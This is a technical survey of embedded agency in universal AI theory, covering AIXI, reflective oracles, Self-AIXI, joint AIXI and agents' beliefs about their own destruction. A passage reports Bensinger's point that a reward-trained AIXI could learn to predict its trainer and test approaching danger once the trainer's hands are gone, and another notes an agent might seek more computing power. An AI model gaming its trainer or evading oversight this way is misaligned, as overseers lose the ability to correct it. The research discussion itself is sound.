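Christiano had considered a similar defence for approximations of AIXI and distrusted it, because it relies on the agent failing to realise something. An agent that could watch its own hardware might see the events that lead to each signal on the outgoing wire, and Model 1 would then lose most of its advantage. The transistor scanner that Xia proposed in Bensinger's dialogue would give the agent this view. If Christiano is right, observing more of its own body could make this kind of agent less reliable. Wyeth's answer is also strongest for the uncomputable AIXI, because a physical model could, in principle, predict any program that engineers can run.

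### What hardened AIXI never comes to believe

Even after successful schooling, hardened AIXI believes that its choices come from outside the physical world, rather than from its processor, and that certain physical events prevent them from taking effect. Wyeth considers this belief enough to avoid the anvil, but it differs from the one Bensinger wanted. The difference could matter when a change to the processor affects how well the agent thinks. Under some approximation schemes, for instance, the agent might regard its earlier, poorer choices as corrupted and seek more computing power to prevent further corruption, though Wyeth could not prove this.

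The agent also learns about its body only when something interferes with its performance. Wyeth thinks it may be unable to conclude, just from the existence of computers, that it might be running on one, but he could not think of a case where this would do harm. He does expect the agent to be incapable of anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions about the world from one's own existence as an observer. He leaves open whether that is a practical defect or only a philosophical objection.

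## Whether an agent can represent itself in its own hypotheses

An agent can learn that it is a physical thing only if its hypothesis class contains a world with the agent in it. AIXI's class contains no such world, because it covers only computable environments and AIXI is uncomputable. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* claims that AIXI could behave optimally in any environment of that class without knowing beforehand which one it faces. But no experience can lead AIXI to conclude that its world contains a working AIXI.

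No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff induction. Suppose one could, one bit at a time. Someone could then write a second program that runs the first and always prints the bit to which the first assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The second program's output is a computable sequence, so Solomonoff induction has to learn to predict it. But the predictions never give the next bit more than a 50 per cent chance, which is a contradiction.

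A more powerful computer doesn't solve the problem. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses oracles to explain why. Oracles are imaginary devices that answer questions no program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. A computer with an oracle for that question could make Solomonoff's predictions. But computers with this oracle can also produce sequences that no ordinary program can, and predicting all of those takes a stronger oracle.

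The designer also can't add AIXI to the list of hypotheses. AIXI plans with a weighted average over its hypotheses, so an extra hypothesis changes the average and makes a different agent, which is again missing from the list. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* for two players who keep adding each other's strategies to their hypotheses. The designer needs a class of hypotheses that already contains the agents that reason with it. Game theorists say that a prior has a grain of truth if it gives some weight to what is really happening. Most of the proposals below are attempts to give an agent a grain of truth about itself.

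### The same gap in a bounded agent

If AIXItl's limits are $l$ bits per program and a time $t$ per cycle, trying every program takes about $t \cdot 2^l$. If $l$ is 20 and each program gets one second, AIXItl needs about a million seconds, or twelve days, for every action. A hypothesis that simulated AIXItl would have to do the same work in one second. Higher limits don't help, because AIXItl's own running time rises with them. Its running time therefore excludes it from its own class of hypotheses. Bensinger described AIXItl as too long a program for that class, but its text can be quite short, since "try every program within these limits" is about as long for large limits as for small ones.

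A defender of AIXItl can reply that a hypothesis can be right about a machine without simulating it. Someone who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still predict that it will win. Similarly, a short, fast program can encode the generalizations that the grey computer in the corner takes twelve days over each action, usually heads for the charger when its battery is low, and stops when someone cuts the power. AIXItl could test all of these, and they cover much of what an agent needs to know to look after its hardware.

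The reply works for regularities the agent has already seen, but less well when the outcome depends on a detail of the agent's code. Suppose an engineer is about to change one line of that code. A hypothesis that only summarizes past behaviour cannot predict the effect, and one based on the code itself must estimate the result of a computation about a million times longer than it has time to run. This requires assigning probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations, a problem researchers call logical uncertainty. How a fast hypothesis could do this reliably for a slow agent is an open problem. The following proposals avoid it by assuming unlimited computing time.

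### An oracle for questions about its own users

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved that there can be an oracle that answers questions about machines that use that same oracle. They called it a reflective oracle. Each question is whether a given machine, after a given history, will print 1 next with a probability greater than a threshold $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$, answers no if it is smaller, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$.

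The last rule is meant to avoid paradox. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate it with a liar, a machine that asks the oracle whether its own probability of printing 1 exceeds one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the liar would always print 0, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the liar would always print 1. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the liar prints 1 exactly half the time, so the probability equals the threshold and the rules allow a random answer. Other thresholds work the same way. If the liar asks about 0.7, the oracle answers yes 30 per cent of the time and the liar prints 1 the other 70 per cent.

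The spoiler from the argument about Solomonoff induction is a liar of this sort. Against a predictor that uses a reflective oracle, it behaves like a fair coin, so 50 per cent is the correct prediction.

The oracle must also handle machines that may never finish. If a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its chance of printing 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5, as long as it always uses the same number. Every machine's probabilities then add up to 1. Meulemans and colleagues consider this a drawback because the oracle assigns the leftover probability arbitrarily, without regard to how simple the hypothesis is.

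In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can make a series of guesses at each answer that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell at any given moment whether it has settled. Without such an approximation, reflective oracles would be of little interest for building agents. They also proved that a reflective oracle cannot decide whether programs stop. If it could, a liar program could use it to work out the oracle's answer about the program itself and then do the opposite, so that even a random answer would not work. The random answers remove just enough information to prevent this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, extends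 the limit-computability result from bits to larger alphabets.

Reflective AIXI is AIXI with such an oracle. Its hypotheses are all the environments that machines using the oracle can produce, and a machine of this kind can also compute reflective AIXI's decisions. Its hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain a second reflective AIXI, and each of the two identical machines that Bensinger imagined meeting could form a correct theory of the other. Because reflective AIXI is limit-computable, an approximation can run on a real computer and be stopped at any time for its current best answer. Wyeth and Hutter point out that nobody has shown this for the original AIXI, and they call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

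The designer of a reflective AIXI builds in the oracle but tells the agent nothing about its body. The agent has to learn from data whether the world contains machines like itself. But its hypotheses are still environments that receive its actions from outside, so it can understand its twin completely without counting its own decisions as events in the world. The oracle also gives a weak agent the exact probabilities of everything a much cleverer machine might do, which no real computer could do. This leaves open how AIXItl should think about a computation that it has no time to run.

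### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced an agent in 2023 that does have beliefs about its own behaviour. Self-AIXI starts out unsure which policy it follows and learns this by watching what it does. It keeps two separate averages, $\xi$ over possible environments and $\zeta$ over possible policies of its own. After a history $h$, it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_a Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h, a),$$

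where $Q_{\xi^\zeta}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI maximizes only over its present action. It predicts its later actions and does not assume that they will be the best ones. A Self-AIXI robot that had passed strong magnets before, and had typed wrong codes afterwards, could therefore expect to do so again and take the longer corridor to the safe.

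The self-model can make up for looking only one step ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot comes to a fork where turning right earns 4 points. Turning left earns nothing at once but leads to a room with a green button worth 10 points and a red one worth 0. If the robot estimates only a 30 per cent chance that it would press green, going left is worth 3 points, so it turns right. Suppose it has also reached such rooms by other routes. There it always presses green, since this takes only one step of foresight, and its estimate rises to 90 per cent. Going left is now worth 9 points, so the robot turns left. Its self-model now reflects one step of planning, and the formula adds another. Once the self-model also predicts the left turn, the robot in effect plans three steps ahead, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that under some further assumptions Self-AIXI's behaviour converges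 to AIXI's.

One of those assumptions excludes the case where the fork is the only way into the room. In that case, a robot that starts at 30 per cent always turns right, so it never sees itself press a button and stays at 30 per cent. Catt and colleagues conjectured that only exotic hypothesis classes would cause this kind of problem, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. For any fixed number of lookahead steps, they construct a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never settles on the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, even though its hypothesis class contains the truth.

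Kim and Lee (2026) found in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that some random exploration removes the difficulty. A robot that occasionally turns left by chance will discover that it presses green. They prove that Self-AIXI then comes within a small margin of the best possible behaviour, without the assumptions that Catt and colleagues needed.

The proof still requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed a class of policies with this property but did not construct one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs such a class using a reflective oracle.

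Self-AIXI learns from data how it behaves, but its designer fixes in advance that its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment and its actions change only its beliefs about its policy. It could learn that it turns left when its battery is low, and that the grey computer in the corner shows a certain pattern whenever it turns left, but it has no hypothesis in which the computer produces the turn. Nor could it conclude, after watching magnets erase other machines, that a magnet would make it forget the code.

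### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter took down the wall in the most direct way. Their joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, so that each hypothesis is a program that predicts both. To judge an action, the agent works out which percepts are likely given its history $h$ and that action:

$$\xi^U(e_t \mid h a_t) = \sum_i w_i(h a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t \mid h a_t), \qquad w_i(h a_t) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h a_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}.$$

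Here $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis with prior weight $w_i$, and $\xi_U$ is Solomonoff's average over all of them. The second formula is Bayes' rule with the agent's latest action included in the evidence. A hypothesis can therefore gain weight by assigning that action a high probability. In AIXI, a hypothesis never gains weight this way.

This lets an agent learn about its body from its own actions, which AIXI cannot do. Suppose joint AIXI gives a probability of 1 per cent to the hypothesis that the grey computer runs it. Under that hypothesis, the computer's state predicts the agent's next action with 90 per cent probability. Under the alternative, each of two actions has a 50 per cent chance. Every correct prediction multiplies the odds that the grey computer runs the agent by 1.8. After ten in a row, the probability is 78 per cent, even though nobody has interfered with the computer by slowing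 it down or holding a magnet to it.

Researchers developed reflective AIXI because they expected joint AIXI to fail. They worried that joint AIXI is also missing from its own class of hypotheses. No program in the class makes its decisions, so no hypothesis generates its actual history, and the usual learning guarantees don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the actions, so they supposed that an adversary picks them and asked whether the agent would still learn to predict its percepts.

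For their negative result they chose about the simplest environment there is. The agent can output 0 or 1, it observes nothing, and its reward is equal to its action. If it outputs 0, 1, 1, 0, the history reads 00111100. Using a theorem that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011, Wyeth and Hutter show that for some endless sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes confident that the reward will copy the action. The probability that it gives to the whole string of rewards shrinks towards zero:

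$$\xi^U(a_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \to 0.$$

AIXI does better here because its prior $\xi^{\text{AI}}$ gives the copying environment a fixed weight, so it never assigns the correct rewards a probability below that weight. Therefore no constant $c > 0$ satisfies $\xi^U \ge c\,\xi^{\text{AI}}$ on every history, which means that joint AIXI's beliefs $\xi^U$ do not dominate AIXI's prior. A predictor that dominates another can do worse than it by only a limited total amount, however long they run. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee relative to AIXI, and Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI has none relative to joint AIXI either.

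The positive result depends on normalizing Solomonoff's average. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Normalization divides each probability by their sum. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, no matter who picks the actions.

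Together, the two results suggest that the agent learns the rule, in the sense that it hardly expects the wrong reward, but keeps suspecting that there will be no next reward at all. Suppose that on a bad sequence it gives the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.0006, which leaves about 0.4 unassigned. Normalization raises the probability of the correct reward to 99.9 per cent. Meulemans and colleagues interpret missing probability of this kind as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. On that reading, normalization helps the agent by making it assume that its history never ends.

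Wyeth and Hutter mention another way to combine the hypotheses, which adjusts their weights only for how well they predicted the percepts. The resulting beliefs dominate both AIXI's and joint AIXI's. But the hypothesis about the grey computer then gains no weight from predicting the agent's actions, which removes the advantage that made joint AIXI attractive.

None of these theorems shows that joint AIXI would fail in use. They assume that the agent takes the harmful actions, whereas a deployed agent would choose its own, and Wyeth and Hutter say that its policy may never produce such a sequence. The harmful sequences are also uncomputable. If an ordinary deterministic program picked the actions in the copying environment, the entire history would be computable and Solomonoff's average would learn it. Joint AIXI is not an ordinary program, so this argument doesn't rule out failure for it.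 Normalization is known to help only in deterministic environments. Whether it also helps when the environment involves chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

### What a predictor gains by being in its own class

Kusum has since shown that a reflective oracle removes the difficulty for both deterministic rules and rules that involve chance. To prove this for the copying rule, let $\xi^O$ be the Solomonoff-style predictor for machines that use the oracle $O$. Let $\alpha$ be any sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the one before it, while the odd bits can be anything, computable or not. Let $\nu$ be the hypothesis that predicts each even bit with certainty by the copying rule and uses $\xi^O$'s prediction for each odd bit.

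Because the oracle answers questions about its own users, a machine in the class can compute $\xi^O$'s predictions, and so $\nu$ belongs to the class. The predictor can therefore do worse than $\nu$ by only a limited amount in total. On odd bits the two agree exactly, and the whole difference comes from the even ones:

$$\sum_{\text{even } t \le n} \ln \frac{1}{\xi^O(\alpha_t \mid \alpha_{<t})} \le (K + C)\ln 2,$$

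where $K$ is the number of bits it takes to describe $\nu$ to someone who already has the predictor, and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 100, there will be fewer than 100 occasions, in all eternity, on which the predictor gives the correct copy a probability below one half.

This argument does not apply to ordinary Solomonoff induction, which has no hypothesis like $\nu$ because no program in its class can compute its predictions. The reflective predictor can represent itself, which makes it better at learning about other things. Kusum's theorems are about prediction, but an agent also has to plan.

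### Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence

Meulemans and colleagues combine joint AIXI's single distribution with a class that contains the agent. Their agents' hypotheses are *universes*, programs that generate an agent's actions and percepts in turn. A universe $\lambda$ may also contain other agents. The agent's prediction $\rho$ is the weighted average over all universes. It includes a self-model, $\rho(a_t \mid h)$, which predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, $\rho(e_t \mid h a_t)$, which predicts the percept that follows. The agent updates the universes' weights by Bayes' rule after each action and each percept.

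Such an agent assumes from the start that one process produces both its actions and its experiences, but it assumes nothing about which process this is, what hardware is involved or what its own program looks like. It also gives every possible history a nonzero probability, so that it can evaluate actions it doesn't expect to take.

Two of the theorems concern self-representation. The first shows that if the true universe is in the agent's hypothesis class, the agent's predictions of its percepts and of its own actions both converge to the truth. The second shows that some classes contain every computable universe as well as the universes in which these agents live. One such class uses a reflective oracle. The other uses a new device that answers only whether $\rho$, the agent's own average, gives the next bit a probability greater than $p$. The new device doesn't assign leftover probability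 arbitrarily, but it forces all agents to share one prior and limits how many questions they can ask before each action, so they can plan only approximately, over a horizon that grows with time.

A preference for simple universes also links an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about others. Suppose an agent whose program takes 1000 bits to describe meets another machine. If it treats the two as unrelated, the probability that the other machine runs exactly the same program is about $2^{-1000}$, and it would take an enormous amount of evidence to overcome this. But a universe with two copies needs only one description of the program and an instruction to repeat it. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the probability is about one in a thousand. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior creates links of this kind, whichever universal machine defines it. This gives some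 support to the commenter who thought that a machine could learn to avoid anvils by watching one fall on its twin, though the proof does not address that case.

Their own example is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. A Cartesian agent defects because defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. An embedded agent that is sure it faces its copy expects the other player to choose as it does, so it compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

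The two kinds of agent differ less than this suggests. In a repeated game, a Cartesian agent can also learn to cooperate if it gives enough prior weight to an environment that copies its actions. This hypothesis is false, because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's, but the agent earns the same points. Meulemans and colleagues note that for every embedded agent that plans without limit, someone could build a Cartesian agent that behaves identically, by giving it $\rho$'s environment model as its only hypothesis. This fits Hutter's view that dualism need not do harm in practice. The embedded agent's advantage is that a general preference for simplicity leads it to the helpful hypothesis, which the designer of a Cartesian agent has to put in by hand.

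Having a self-model is also different from using it. The ideal version of these agents picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward under

$$\rho^\pi(a_1e_1 \ldots a_te_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\,\rho(e_i \mid h_i a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the history before cycle $i$. The self-model does not appear in this formula, because $\pi$ has taken its place. The planner therefore assumes, as AIXI does, that it will carry out its later choices with its history intact. The robot on its way to the safe could correctly predict that it will type the wrong code after passing the magnet, and still choose the short corridor on a plan in which it types the right one.

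Versions that look only $k$ steps ahead rely on the self-model for everything after that. They would take the magnet into account if the keypad is more than $k$ steps away. But like Self-AIXI, these versions can get stuck for any fixed $k$. To guarantee that they approach the best policy, Meulemans and colleagues let $k$ grow without limit, which brings back the assumption about later choices.

Even an agent with a grain of truth may act badly on beliefs it never tests. Any deterministic behavior is the best response under some beliefs that the agent's experience never contradicts. A Cartesian agent might believe that turning left leads to disaster. An embedded agent can also believe that only agents in disastrous universes turn left, so that turning left would be evidence that it is in one. Either agent keeps turning right, so it never finds out that it is wrong.

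## Mistakes that destroy the agent before it can learn

An agent that wrongly expects disaster on the left keeps turning right and misses only the rewards on the left. Wrongly expecting safety can be far worse. If an anvil hangs over the left-hand path and the agent thinks the path is safe, its first left turn produces the evidence that would correct its belief, but the anvil destroys the agent before it can use that evidence.

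V_V thinks that this is the real difficulty in the anvil problem, and that Cartesian agents are no worse off than others. Any agent that learns by trial and error begins with an inaccurate model of its world, or it would have nothing to learn. If some of its actions have effects it can't undo, it may take one of them before its model has improved. Much of the theory of learning by reward avoids this problem by assuming that the world is *ergodic*, meaning that a suitable policy can get the agent from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. The real world is not ergodic, and V_V argues that the problem is the same whether or not the agent can represent itself.

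V_V concluded that agents generally need prior knowledge in a world where a mistake can destroy them before they can learn. People know without trying it that cutting off a finger would be bad, and V_V thought this knowledge is hard-coded in the brain. An AI that has to operate without supervision would need something equivalent. V_V expected a capable learner to work out a model of its own body from data, but still wanted the designer to build in some prior knowledge.

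Bensinger replied, as in his dialogue, that people learn about death by generalizing from what happens to others, and don't rely only on what evolution gave them. V_V answered that people have an innate concept of being dead and assume that a world in which they are dead is worth little to them. They then learn by induction which things could kill them. In both accounts, people learn from experience that anvils are deadly, but the accounts differ on what lets a person apply this to themselves.

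In the comments under *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger also distinguished two reasons an agent might drop an anvil on its own head. A newborn might do it because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone. A Cartesian agent might do it even after seeing many such accidents, because its prior keeps it from concluding that the same could happen to it. A designer can't remove all of an agent's ignorance but might be able to remove this bias, which the agent may never correct by itself. This seems a fair answer to V_V, because although irreversible errors threaten every learner, a bad prior can add to the danger.

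### How much belief is enough

Suppose an agent is considering a test that will earn it 20 units of reward if it survives. If the test destroys it, it loses the 1,000 units it would otherwise have gone on to earn. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to its destruction. It runs the test if

$$20(1-p) > 1000\,p, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{20}{1020} \approx 2\%.$$

Suppose the agent can test whether it runs on the grey computer in the corner by dropping an anvil on it, which will destroy the agent if it does. An agent that gives this hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent expects to gain 9.8 units on average and drops the anvil. At 3 per cent it expects to lose 10.6 and leaves the anvil alone. The designer therefore has to give the hypothesis more than a tiny weight, but doesn't have to favour it strongly. The agent could also pass the break-even point of about 2 per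 cent by learning. In the earlier example, a single harmless slowdown of the computer raised the probability from 1 per cent to 8. If the computer does run the agent, an agent that starts at 1 per cent survives only if it sees evidence like this before it has the chance to drop the anvil.

The threshold depends on the size of the reward. If the reward for the test is 200 units, the agent will run it at any probability of destruction below 17 per cent. To choose a safe prior, a designer therefore has to know roughly what rewards the agent will expect.

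The same figures apply to Bensinger's programs M and N, where N, the accurate one, was 10 bits longer. The agent will leave the anvil alone only if the odds in favor of N are at least one to fifty, so N could be at most 5 bits longer than M. With a gap of 10 bits, the agent would have to value its survival at more than 20,000 units to leave the anvil alone.

Even an agent with accurate beliefs will take risks that may destroy it. If it comes across a hundred different tests, each with a true 1 per cent chance of killing it, and judges every one worth running, it has a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. A commenter under Bensinger's dialogue thought designers could tolerate this, since people accept some risk to their own lives and a suicidally foolish AIXI would only waste money.

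This assumes that the agent counts destruction as a loss. An agent that expects its percepts to go on much as before, even after it is destroyed, would not expect to lose the 1,000 units.

### Punishing the approach to danger

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia would leave AIXI's beliefs alone and use rewards to change its behaviour. Hutter suggests that a person could watch AIXI and press a button whenever it does the right thing, and Xia adds a button for punishment. The trainer would take away a little reward when AIXI began to lift the anvil or approached the rim of a volcano. AIXI would then keep away from both without understanding what death is.

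Training an agent to avoid a fatal danger is easiest when the agent doesn't need to go near it. A robot that is trying to cure cancer can stay away from cliffs, so its trainers can punish it for going anywhere near one. A robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement may be fatal, with no warning beforehand. Xia points out that Solomonoff induction is extremely good at generalizing. If eight deadly things have hurt AIXI more and more as they came closer, it should predict the danger of a ninth quite well.

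Bensinger objected that training AIXI by punishment would teach it to predict the trainer. If a danger is so unusual that the trainer would probably overlook it, AIXI expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid it. AIXI may also notice that punishments come only when somebody's hands are near the button. A good Bayesian would test what happens when the hands are gone, and would discover that it can approach the danger without being punished.

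The size of the punishments also matters. In an invented example, the trainer takes away 1 point when AIXI is four metres from the edge, 2 at three metres, 4 at two and 8 at one. AIXI might then expect to lose 16 points by going over. If it also thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of finding 1,000 points at the bottom, the jump is worth 34 points on average, so it jumps. Its training led it to expect a brief punishment, but after the fall it receives zero reward for the rest of time.

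Xia suggests punishments that grow towards infinity, but drops the idea when Bensinger points out that even a very improbable infinite loss would outweigh everything else. A finite punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn. Bensinger accepts that this might keep AIXI off the cliff, but avoiding the punishment might then dominate everything it does. He also thinks it is risky to rely on people to trick an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that would never come.

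### Editing the hypotheses

Xia then tries to change what AIXI expects. AIXI ignores rewards beyond a fixed horizon, so it arguably already treats the horizon as its death. But the programmer sets the horizon in advance, and an anvil can fall on AIXI long before then.

Xia's next idea is to delete every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after percepts that the programmer recognises as a sign of imminent death, and to redistribute their weight among the rest. If the camera showed an anvil a few centimetres away and getting closer, all the remaining hypotheses would predict the lowest possible reward. Bensinger doesn't see how anyone could write this rule down, because the programmers would have to work out beforehand every sequence of images that a camera might record just before the agent is destroyed.

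Another proposal is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to go back there if it loses its body. Bensinger thinks this false belief would spread to other subjects. If the fear is strong enough to stop AIXI from ever testing the belief, it may also scare AIXI away from harmless things. If AIXI does test the belief, it will eventually learn that people put it in a hell chamber for a while and that anvils have no connection to the chamber.

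A special symbol for death looks more promising. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that print 0s and 1s, and Xia would let them also print a 2 to represent death. A program could still print a 2 and then return to 0s and 1s, so Xia also deletes every program that prints anything other than 2 after its first 2. This rule is easy to state exactly. Xia adds that programs that halt, and so print nothing more, would serve the same purpose.

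Bensinger grants that AIXI could then represent something like death, but he doesn't think it would expect death when it should. A program that stops needs an extra rule, as program N does, and AIXI has never seen a 2. For AIXI, he writes, predicting the end of the sequence is like predicting that 6, 4, 2 will be followed by the word PINEAPPLE. He also imagines a person whose toaster has burned and cut them in implausible ways all morning. That person has good reason to expect another injury, but very little reason to think the universe will end if they try to make toast again.

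With the invented rewards from the threshold calculation, AIXI would leave the anvil alone only if the programs that end there held at least about 2 per cent of the weight. If the designer raised the weight of every program that ends, wherever it ends, AIXI would become more averse to pillows as well as anvils, because the change wouldn't distinguish deadly events from harmless ones.

### Missing probability as an estimate of death

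The hypotheses that Xia wanted to add are, in effect, already there. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. After a history $h$ and an action $a_t$, the estimate is

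$$L_\xi(h a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h a_t).$$

If AIXI assigns a 60 per cent probability to a bright picture, 30 per cent to a dark one, and zero to any other percept, the remaining 10 per cent is the probability it assigns to its own death. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and so cannot act again.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes reward behaves exactly as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent can therefore take death into account without having a symbol for it. But nobody chose the value 0, and it stays the same when the designer changes all the other rewards.

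Adding the same number to every reward can therefore change what an agent prefers, which it doesn't in the usual theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot can choose between a safe job with a reward of 0.7 and a risky one with a reward of 0.9 but a 10 per cent chance of killing it before it receives the reward. It can also destroy itself at once. The table shows what each option is worth when the designer adds a constant to both rewards.

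| Added to each payment | Safe job | Risky job | Self-destruction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.81 | 0 | risky job |
| +2 | 2.7 | 2.61 | 0 | safe job |
| −1 | −0.3 | −0.09 | 0 | self-destruction |

Martin and colleagues prove what happens in the two extreme cases for an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain and immediate death, as long as another action has positive value. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough. They admit that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too. For Xia's trainers, the result means that negative rewards could backfire, because an agent that expected more punishment than reward from the rest of its life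 would have a reason to jump.

AIXI doesn't know its environment, and its estimate of the danger changes with experience. Let $\mu$ be the true world, in which some actions may kill the agent, and let $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ be a safe copy of it, with the same percepts in the same proportions but no death. Each time the agent survives, Bayes' rule changes the odds between the two:

$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}} \,(1 - L_\mu).$$

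Only the agent's death could be evidence that its world is dangerous, and a dead agent can't update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues show that however dangerous the world is, AIXI's estimate of the probability that the actions it actually takes will kill it falls towards zero.

Suppose that crossing a corridor kills a robot one time in ten. The robot initially thinks it equally likely that the corridor is this dangerous or completely safe, so it estimates a 5 per cent chance of dying on each crossing. It would refuse to cross for a reward of 20 units if dying meant losing 1,000. Now its operators force it to cross 14 times. It has a 23 per cent chance of surviving all 14 crossings, and it does. Its estimate of the danger falls to 1.9 per cent, so it will now cross voluntarily, although it actually loses an average of 82 units per crossing.

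An agent that never takes the risk keeps its original belief about it. Martin and colleagues give the example of a cliff where jumping means certain death and every other action is safe. AIXI does not jump, so it sees nothing that distinguishes the dangerous world from the safe copy, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. It becomes sure only that it will live forever as long as it doesn't jump.

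These results show that Bensinger was too quick to conclude that AIXI cannot represent death. They don't answer his point about weight, because the missing probability comes from programs that stop printing, and nothing in the mathematics makes those programs stop when an anvil falls. His reply to V_V is also somewhat stronger in light of these results. A robot that found another robot of the same model dead in the corridor would have evidence it could never get from its own survival, if it could apply that evidence to itself.

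### Agents that must try everything

V_V's claim about irreversible errors was informal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove something close to it for agents that meet a standard called asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, the standard requires that in every computable environment $\nu$ the agent's expected reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from its present position:

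$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

This standard is weak, because an agent that has fallen into a pit still meets it if it does as well as any agent could from there.

But the agent has to meet this standard in every computable environment, so it has to try everything again and again. Suppose it has stood under a swinging anvil seven times, earned nothing, and given up. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen and in which an eighth attempt leads to the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never makes that attempt would fall short in that environment. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If every attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a hundred attempts is at most 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving a thousand is at most about one in 23,000.

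The agent can avoid destruction only if, from some point on, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A chess program can play well without being able to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lack such opportunities only if it had lost much of its power to act. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

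The theorem depends on an assumption, called No Heaven, that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that knew it had secured such reward could stop exploring. According to the paper, the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far would end up destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

A designer has more control over another condition, that the agent rules out no computable environment in advance. The theorem would not apply to an agent whose prior gave zero weight to every world in which an anvil leads to paradise, but that agent would never find out if it lived in such a world. The proof doesn't depend on whether the agent can represent itself, so a naturalized agent that met the same standard would also end up under the anvil, and V_V is right that a better self-model would not be enough.

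AIXI does not meet the standard, which may keep it from being destroyed. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example in which action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of one half that action 1 never gives a reward and one quarter that it does so from the beginning, and each cycle counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. At the start, trying action 1 once is worth about 0.59 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. If it tries action 1 at cycle 100 and gets nothing, it is 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops exploring for good.

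AIXI stops exploring when its prior and past observations make further tests look too risky, and they think this is reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know. Whether AIXI stops before or after it drops the anvil on itself depends on its prior.

Cohen and colleagues propose giving the agent a mentor rather than a better prior. Their agent, Mentee, doesn't explore by itself. It sometimes lets the mentor choose its action, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less, provided the stretch of future it cares about doesn't keep growing. The mentor can be mediocre at the task as long as it doesn't do anything disastrous.

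A mentor also needs less knowledge than Xia's trainer, who has to recognise a danger to punish the agent for approaching it. A mentor may never do the dangerous thing because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even without knowing that it is dangerous. When Mentee chooses for itself, though, it takes the action with the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs, so a poor prior could still lead it to the anvil.

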